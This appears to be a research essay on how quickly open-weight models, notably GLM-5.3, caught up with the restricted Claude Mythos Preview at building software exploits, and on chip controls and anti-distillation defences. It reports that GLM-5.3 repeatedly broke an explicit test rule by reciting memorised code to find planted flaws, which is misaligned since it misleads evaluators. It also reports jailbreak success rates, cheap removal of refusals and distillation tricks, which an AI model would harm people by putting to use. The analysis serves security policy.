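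The average price that Chinese developers charge for output tokens rose from about 12 yuan per million in early 2025 to 22 yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to 吕. Much of that rise may reflect better models, but DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro when it was already on sale. Such increases matter less for open-weight models, because other companies can host the same weights and charge less than the developer. But open-weight models are not always cheap. In July, the investor Tunguz (2026) found that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest was about 90% cheaper.

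Small models, which developers often distil from larger ones, reduce the price further. They can cost less to run even when they need more tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash generated 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with a median of 64 million for models in its price range, but the whole evaluation cost only $138.

The cheaper models are also less capable. In *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, the security company Semgrep tested how many real flaws different models found in code and what each find cost. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 6.7% of the flaws at 2 cents each, GLM-5.3 found 13.9% at 15 cents each, and Claude Opus 5 found 58.8% at 44 cents each. The cheap model may be enough for an attacker who needs just one flaw, but a defender who has to find every flaw needs the expensive one.

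The argument from heavy inference is therefore strong for the frontier and fairly weak for a fixed capability. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* defended counting inference as part of a capability's cost, but conceded that it would hardly matter if any of the cheap tasks models could then do were catastrophically dangerous. The commenter thought models were still far from that point. In hacking they are now much closer to it, since an attack on a small, weakly defended network may cost a few hundred dollars.

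### The skill to set up an agent

Carrying out an attack with an open-weight model used to require expertise in installing the model on suitable hardware, removing its refusals, connecting it to hacking tools and choosing a target. A commenter on Saxe's essay suggested that criminals had made so little use of DeepSeek's V4 models because large models were hard to deploy and monitoring made outside hosts risky.

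Removing refusals now takes almost no skill. Fasano and colleagues report that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from the weights at about $1,200. Only one person has to pay this, because others can use the modified model once it is published. A group called DeAlignAI has already published a version of GLM-5.3-Flash that, by its own account, refuses none of the requests on a standard test of harmful tasks.

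Agent software spreads the same way. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Advice is also easy to find. A security consultant told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

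The model can also do more of the work itself. Vonk describes a test in which an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 attack a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. But a specialist can do more with that hour than a beginner could, because the researcher knew which part of the browser to attack and could probably tell whether the model was making progress.

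Ament and colleagues set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, yet their work on Firefox cost more than $100,000. Much of that went on preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the target, and a criminal could avoid part of this expense by attacking real users. The rest of the spending suggests that the $1,000 price applies to someone who already has a working method. Once such a method is public or for sale, others can reuse it.

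### Who still cannot afford it

Cost is no longer a barrier to carrying out one attack if an open-weight model is capable of it. The tokens cost between a few dollars and a few thousand, and a hosting company supplies the hardware. Almost everyone with a serious plan has that much money, though lack of skill or fear of leaving a record still stops some of them.

An individual who wants no record at all has to use a smaller model and work more slowly. Suppose an attack takes 100 million tokens, of which 1% are new text and the rest are rereading. At 20 tokens a second, the writing alone takes 14 hours, and the rereading may add days. Having to buy a $10,000 computer and wait a week will deter people who are only curious, but is unlikely to deter a criminal who expects to earn more than the computer costs. Most individuals still can't run their own copy of Kimi K3 at full speed unless they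 rent hardware, and the rental company knows who is paying.

Private use by the general public is further away. If the 2025 lag of 6 to 12 months held for hacking, a model that runs on one gaming card would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. It will probably take longer, because small models do worse on long tasks and Mythos Preview was well ahead of the earlier trend.

Cost matters most when an attacker runs many agents. A thousand attacks at GLM-5.2's price of $46 each cost $46,000, which a criminal group could recover from one large ransom. Whether such a campaign is profitable depends on how many targets are both vulnerable and valuable. In an Anthropic test on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, GPT-5's search cost $3,476 and produced exploits worth $3,694, a margin of 6%. If prices fell five- to tenfold in a year, the same search would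 cost about $350 to $700, and many more such searches would be profitable, at least until owners fixed the flaws or other thieves exploited them first.

Running a permanent fleet of a thousand agents, each using 100 million tokens a day, would cost about $17 million a year at GLM-5.2's price. A state or a very successful criminal group can pay that, but few others can. A hosting company is also much more likely to notice a customer of that size. A year later, at the same rates of decline, the annual cost would be $1.7 to $3.4 million, so even this barrier may last only a year or two longer than the others.

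## How long the restriction of Claude Mythos Preview lasted

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to chosen defenders. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that built browser exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Most of the dates in between are public, so we can estimate all three periods of exclusivity for one capability, building working exploits without human help. The estimates depend a good deal on what counts as matching Mythos Preview.

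### From one model to several

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed the April jump in capability, finding that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. It was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". In its June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI estimated that the jump in exploit building was worth seven months of ordinary progress, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

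OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out before the end of April. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested and the second to complete one of the simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Some people concluded that Mythos Preview was not exceptional.

Epoch AI gives two reasons for that impression. Testers had run some benchmarks on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and not on the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received. Several benchmarks were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. Harder tests did show a difference. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it when Epoch AI published its review.

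OpenAI narrowed the gap further with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. On 14 May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting it was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. By 23 June, an improved version outperformed Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

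Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell a similar model. On 22 May and 2 June, it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) describes as the first model of its class open to everyone. Outsiders can't tell what changed between 2 and 9 June. Fable 5's safeguards block hacking requests, so the release did not give the public Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits.

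Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios, the company had deliberately trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai copied Anthropic's approach on a small scale, giving the model only to selected security partners for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

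Two weeks is very little time for repairs. By Anthropic's count, developers take that long on average to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and users then have to install the patch.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

In the most direct comparison, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported on 29 September that GLM-5.3 had built 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also made 410 attempts, the success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

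Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's free one. A finding that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, with safeguards that failed in 64 to 100% of tests, gives people a reason to buy Claude and to restrict open weights. It also makes Anthropic's warnings in April look accurate. Still, a company gains little prestige by admitting that a cheaper rival has caught up with a model it withheld, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

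Tests by other organizations confirm that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for an open-weight model. CAISI, which does not sell models, found in an assessment published on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was more capable at hacking than any other open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

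Z.ai itself reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can trigger known flaws. That was higher than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Epoch AI had suspected since June that CyberGym was essentially saturated, so a lead there means little. On ExploitBench, which is harder, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored below both American models.

One reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview is its performance in tests by Irregular, a security research firm. Irregular uses 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover when something fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI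 model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that it still trailed the leading models.

GLM-5.3 probably trailed Mythos Preview as well. In the figures that Epoch AI collected, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on Irregular's benchmark, and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. GLM-5.3 succeeded in only three of 13 scenarios, so it would have completed at most 23% of its runs, even if it never failed in those three. That puts it behind if Irregular used the same scenarios for all the models.

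The other reason is Epoch AI's hacking index, on which Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before the end of August is late January to late February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

In one set of tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which makes a planted change easier to spot. The researchers had not forbidden this at first, but after they explicitly banned it, GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke the rule. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, so the problem weakens tests of flaw-finding in general. Scores on well-known code overstate how well a model would do on a company's private software.

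Memory may also have helped in Anthropic's browser test, because it used known flaws. But memory probably doesn't explain what Ament and colleagues saw in October, when GLM-5.3 broke into six recent Firefox releases through flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Those flaws were so new that exploits for them were unlikely to be in the model's training data.

On balance, GLM-5.3 seems to have matched Mythos Preview at turning a known browser flaw into an exploit, but not at completing a long attack. The dates below refer to the first skill.

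### The three periods

| Period | What ended it | When | Length from 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone, lenient match | GPT-5.5 does about as well in AISI's tests | By the end of April | About three weeks |
| One developer alone, strict match | GPT-5.5-Cyber equals or beats the Mythos models | Reported on 14 May and 23 June | At most 37 or 77 days |
| Safeguarded closed models only | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | About 28 August | About 143 days |
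| No cheap private use, on a $10,000 computer | GLM-5.3-Flash, if it is good enough | By October | About six months |
| No cheap private use, on one gaming card | Nothing yet | Still running on 5 December | At least 242 days |

Anthropic was the only one with the capability for longer than the first two rows show. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assumed, the period was about seven weeks longer.

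The most certain figure is the length of the safeguarded period, a little under five months. Users willing to rent hardware could use the capability cheaply from the same day, though they would leave a payment record. The date for the $10,000 computer is much less certain because it rests on one inexpensive Chrome exploit by GLM-5.3-Flash. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of the smaller model with Mythos Preview.

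Five months is shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June, when it announced the expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. One company released such a model without safeguards 87 days later. The forecast was about many companies, so it may still prove right.

The length of the safeguarded period also depended partly on Z.ai's decisions to train GLM-5.3 heavily on security tasks and then publish it. If Z.ai had kept the model closed, the period would probably have lasted only about two months longer, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, both strong at exploits, were also available as open weights by early November.

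Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, but restricting it did not provide seven months of protection. Developers should not assume that such a lead will always provide equally long protection. One case is not enough to estimate how long restrictions typically last, and it is an even poorer guide to other fields, such as biology.

### What defenders did with the time

In its progress report of 22 May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than its team expects from human testers. Some partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

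Fixing them was slower. Anthropic gave no count of its partners' fixes apart from Mozilla's 271 to Firefox, though the latest release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The figures are more complete for open-source software, where Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws in open-source software |
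|---|---|
| Mythos Preview estimated that it had found | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported some of the 530 flaws without checking them first, because the maintainers asked it to. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, maintainers had patched 97 (6%) of the 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

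These numbers come from the seventh week of a restriction that lasted about twenty, and there seems to be no later public count. Many more patches must have arrived over the summer, because developers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that deadline had passed by 20 August for everything reported by 22 May. But flaws that Anthropic reported after 30 May were still within their 90 days when Z.ai published the weights, and more than 4,000 suspected serious flaws had not yet been checked on 22 May. A large share of the flaws Mythos Preview found in open-source software were therefore probably still unrepaired at the end of August.

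The security expert Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project a fantastic piece of public relations. Schneier pointed out that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal practice, and Anthropic promised to publish more once the patches were widespread, but outsiders have still had to take most of the total on trust.

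Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review partly supports this. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's clearest advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

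If that is right, the restriction did not give defenders the ability to repair software, because they could have started earlier with models already on sale. Many started using those models after Glasswing drew attention to the problem. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws through Claude Security, a product Anthropic was promoting in the same report. They were fixing their own code, which is much quicker than asking a volunteer to fix it.

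### Who was left out

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, described Glasswing as access for a few major technology companies. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented among the first partners. Organisations in those industries were among the roughly 150 that joined later, so they had at most 87 days with the model before GLM-5.3's weights came out, compared with 143 for the first partners.

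The roughly 200 partner organisations were also a tiny fraction of those that needed help. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It chose partners for which it thought a major attack could usually affect more than 100 million people. That selection makes sense if a few suppliers' repairs protect everyone downstream, but those repairs don't help a water company that runs old software nobody maintains.

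Safeguards can block defenders who need urgent help. When Hugging Face tried to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the leading American models refused to help, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argued that gated releases risk concentrating power in a few companies and agencies, while diverting money and attention from the weaknesses that make attacks so harmful. A few days earlier, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had read a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries as a sign that they no longer thought these abilities could be kept from malicious users. Uren was right about the trend, as GLM-5.3 showed two months later. But the debate was not yet moot in June, because two months matter when a serious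 flaw takes two weeks to patch.

### After the weights came out

No public disaster followed in the first weeks after Z.ai published the weights. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, an essay from the autumn, Lambert took this as evidence that the fears about Mythos had been exaggerated. He argued that people who warned about open weights had in effect made a testable prediction of harm on a scale not seen before AI, but little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold. Lambert also argued that if Mythos had accidentally become open-weight in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk.

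The lack of an attack publicly tied to GLM-5.3 after six weeks is weak evidence about whether criminals were using it, because attacks are slow to attribute. Victims often take months to notice an intrusion, and an exploit may not show which model wrote it. Attacks that use a private copy of GLM-5.3 are especially hard to trace because the developer has no logs to search. The lack of a known attack is better evidence against the most extreme fears, such as a collapse of hospitals or payment systems, because people would notice that whichever model caused it.

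But in October, a wave of critical flaws became public, including some in the software platform GitLab, and emergency response teams were under strain. People in the industry called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument on 30 October but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software, and that some people in AI safety had described the risk reasonably.

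The October wave of disclosed flaws does not settle the argument either way, because successful defenders would produce such a wave too. They have to announce a flaw to get users to install the fix. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the same month was a real attack, but the FBI blamed North Korea, and Binance described months of preparation, sham job interviews and a hijacked internal AI tool. None of these details links the theft to GLM-5.3.

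Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit that Ament and colleagues built, a criminal has to set up a website and get people with the right version of the browser to visit it. This is a fair reason to expect harm to rise gradually. But in the same experiment, GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from Mozilla's published fixes, so each fix that defenders publish gives attackers another clue until users update.

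The claim about April is the weakest part of Lambert's argument. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent twenty weeks repairing the most widely used software, so a calm September can't show what would have happened if everyone had had Mythos in the spring. The calm may mean that the danger was always small or that the restriction worked. Investigators could begin to distinguish these explanations by checking which flaws attackers use against organisations that have not updated their software. If Glasswing partners fixed many of those flaws between April and August, the delay probably prevented attacks on organisations that did update.

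## Attempts to lengthen the delay

Since Z.ai published GLM-5.3, governments and AI companies have tried to make the next restriction last longer. Most of their measures slow followers by limiting their chips or stopping them from copying. Others control when a developer releases a model or who learns what the model has discovered.

### Limits on chips

US export controls on advanced chips are meant to slow independent training. A follower with too few of these chips has to wait until better algorithms bring a capability within its reach. The controls on China began in October 2022, and officials have had to close gaps in them ever since. Quartz (2026) reported in May that, under new US Commerce Department guidance, the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

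Renting chips in other countries was still legal. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described this as a loophole that Moonshot was trying to use in early November. CNBC reported that Moonshot wanted at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026).

The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls announced a rule against such arrangements on 15 November, and it took effect four days later (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant"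 is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Moonshot's 8,000 chips would have exceeded the threshold more than tenfold.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt from this second requirement.

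The best evidence that this will slow anyone is Moonshot's own forecast. People who spoke to Reuters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each model is three months behind the frontier on the day of release, then with releases every six months the lag grows to nine months before the next model arrives and averages six. With yearly releases, it grows to fifteen months and averages nine. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, or more if less compute also makes each model weaker. Other publishers can release models in the meantime, but the best-placed ones are also Chinese and face the same rule.

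Total loss is the worst case for Moonshot, and the rule leaves several ways around it. A company can stay under the threshold. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 H200s could supply in about five months. A company can also spread its work over several data centres, although the rule adds together centres networked to work as one. Smugglers can bring chips into China. The US government also loosened its own controls in January, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review.

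A common objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. The Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites Chinese analysts who accept that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced compute but expect demand for affordable AI to speed up the switch to domestic chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, makes it possible to test this objection. It estimates how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese companies can use under two policies. In the looser one, Chinese companies rent chips through big American cloud companies. In the stricter one, the government stops remote access and smuggling and revokes the H200 licences.

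| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

Even if strict controls were the whole reason Chinese production grew fast, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under loose controls and slow growth. On these estimates, the objection shows that strict controls could achieve nothing by 2030, but not that they would backfire by then, though China would still have the factories after 2030.

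Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the compute gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. In the simple model of training costs, halving a rival's compute relative to the leader's delays the rival by about 3.5 to 7.5 months. This conversion is rough because the gap compares whole countries and includes the chips that serve customers, while a training run depends on the chips one company can gather in one place. Rhodium Group thinks neither policy is likely in its pure form and expects a muddled policy between the two.

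### Defences against distillation

Chip controls are less effective if followers can save compute by copying leading models through distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) made this point two days before the new rule took effect. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, it more than offsets a doubling of the compute gap.

After the campaigns against Claude, Anthropic made its models' reasoning much harder to collect. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 许 describes three layers of defence. Customers who opened accounts after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the record of a conversation with the newest models. Distillers had edited these records so that they could try repeatedly to extract protected reasoning. A classifier blocks known tricks, such as asking Claude to translate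 its earlier reasoning into another language, and wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. Anthropic sets tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged them for blocked requests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Alibaba's campaign involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July, so even a 99% cut would have left about 1.5 million. That is nearly twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, though the comparison overstates the usable data left, since not every exchange is a useful training example. The same cut to a campaign the size of DeepSeek's, which had 12 million exchanges, would have left only about 120,000.

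A model's answers are still useful for training other models when its full reasoning is hidden. In Anthropic's test, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, only 8.6 points lower. The students presumably had some of this ability before the training.

There is now some sign that these measures have slowed an actual follower. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model of 750 billion parameters and said a new design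 made it as good as models three or four times the size.

This defence works only if every developer of a good teacher model adopts it, because distillers can move to a less protected one. Anthropic called for coordinated action in February, and by October it was urging other developers and hosting companies to build similar defences. Z.ai had already switched to a less protected model when Fable's safeguards hindered it. But developers have a financial reason not to block distillers, who are paying customers. Anthropic turned away traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. A competitor that does nothing keeps that revenue, while everyone bears the consequences of followers catching up faster.

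Governments can't filter a company's traffic, but they can give companies more reason to act against distillation. So far, US security agencies have issued public warnings about it, including one in September. A legal duty to detect distillation would go further, but it would not bind a Chinese developer that releases open weights, which anyone can distill from.

### Whether followers publish their weights

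A developer that later matches a dangerous capability can still keep its model's weights private. Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November, according to Bloomberg, although it had published those of many earlier Qwen models. Such decisions can directly lengthen the open-weight lag.

According to Raschka's figures for December, Chinese developers could have lengthened the lag by about three months, but only if all of them had closed their models. If four companies can build a capability and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping it closed, the chance that all four do so is 41%. One company's decision to keep a capability closed therefore matters much less than it seems to people at that company.

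Companies' decisions about whether to publish model weights are not really independent, which could help lengthen the delay. Companies that see Alibaba earn more from a closed model may close theirs too, especially because others can sell access to a published model in competition with its developer. In October, 42 companies were selling access to GLM-5.3. A serious attack traced to an open-weight model could also change companies' decisions quickly, as could an order from Beijing, which would reach nearly all the leading publishers at once. At present, however, the Chinese government leans toward open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Xi Jinping has backed them while stressing human control over AI, and that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

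The chip rule's effect on these decisions is hard to predict. If each new model takes a year instead of six months, its developer has more reason to keep it closed and earn money from it. But a company that is short of chips can't serve many customers itself, and publishing the weights would still win it users and attention because others could run the model. Publishing weights for this reason could shorten the delay that the rule is supposed to create.

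### Government review before release

The US government has tried to influence releases by American developers. An executive order in early June 2026 set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Less than two weeks later, the government restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models, which prompted the worldwide shutdown, and barred the public release of OpenAI's newest model. It lifted both restrictions around the end of the month. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) criticises this as an arbitrary process with unknown standards and contested legal authority.

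This kind of review can give officials time to test a model and warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but it does little to slow rivals. A rival that trains independently doesn't have to wait for the review, and one that distils the new model loses at most a month's access to it. The June shutdown also cut off defenders, and Z.ai still published a comparable model two months later.

The process also leaves out open-source models, whose release ends the safeguarded period. The Next Web reports that the framework so far covers only certain closed models. Extending it to open models would be difficult. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that a reviewer can approve a closed model partly because of its safeguards, but attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, so the threshold for approving one may be prohibitively high. They want CAISI to develop tests that assume the safeguards will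 fail. Such tests would be useful even for models that the United States can't block, because defenders could learn from them when a capability had become public.

The November rule on chips also removed an export classification for AI model weights. A January 2025 regulation had created the classification, but the government announced that May that it would not enforce the regulation and has now rescinded most of it. The classification exempted published weights, so it would not have stopped a company from posting a model online for anyone to download.

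American officials cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its models, but they can discourage Americans from using them. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, the chairs recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That might protect users from hidden faults in the models, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one. The chairs also want stronger American open models. If that led to open models at the frontier, it would shorten the open-weight lag, because anyone can download an open model, whichever country it comes from.

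### Keeping a discovery secret

Sometimes a model's discovery is dangerous by itself. In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies confirmed in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported them to the government and do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

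The statement announced no pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies have restricted access to the research. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

A mathematical discovery is harder to contain than a model. One person can remember and repeat it, so limits on outgoing data don't protect it, and another laboratory can find it independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in an article that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The companies' own account supports her argument, since two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months. A third with a model of similar ability could probably do the same, and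 it would now know that there is something to find.

A pause would still have some value, since fewer people would know the details and a leak would be less likely while others repair their systems. But the pause would also stop the two companies from finding the next weakness before someone else does, and it would bind only the laboratories that agreed to it.

The secrecy is worthwhile here because a repair already exists. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had been several years away from moving their own systems to these methods, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. That is up to seven months after the announcement, about as long as an open-weight model has recently taken to catch up in hacking. Organisations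 that take longer can't count on the attack method staying secret. Secrecy also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and could decrypt once the attack method is known.

### Rivals and small groups

Chip controls and defences against distillation are the measures most likely to slow rivals at the frontier. Each makes the other more effective, because distilling from a stronger model reduces the compute a developer needs. Tao cites a CNBC report that the two together could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. If Moonshot's estimate is right and both measures hold, an average open-weight lag of eight or nine months next year seems plausible. One leak of weights, or one strong model from a company outside the controls, would make that figure irrelevant.

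Small groups benefit from followers' progress only when somebody publishes. Anything that slows the publisher therefore delays small groups too, but none of these measures keeps the capability from them after publication. The chip rule's threshold is equivalent to about 95 machines with eight H200s each, while an attacker can run GLM-5.3 on one such machine. The rule applies to companies from particular countries, not to criminals elsewhere. The rule may also make renting chips slightly cheaper. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, though a single month's change could have other causes.

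Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues from similar facts that Washington overrates chip controls, because AI is more like malware than uranium, hard to contain and easy to adapt. It recommends monitoring and securing the services through which people use AI instead. The argument about chips is largely right once a capability is public, but monitoring can't reach a model on a private machine either. Securing the systems that attackers target works even against private copies. The case against chip controls is weaker before a capability is public, when a few months of delay give defenders more time to secure those systems.

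## How long past technological monopolies lasted

Governments and companies tried to keep powerful technologies to themselves long before language models existed. Historians know the outcomes of many of those attempts, and in a few cases the people involved wrote down how long they expected their monopoly to last. They often badly overestimated or underestimated how fast the technology would spread.

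### The American atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. In April 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Truman that no other country could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States almost certainly could not keep it indefinitely (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

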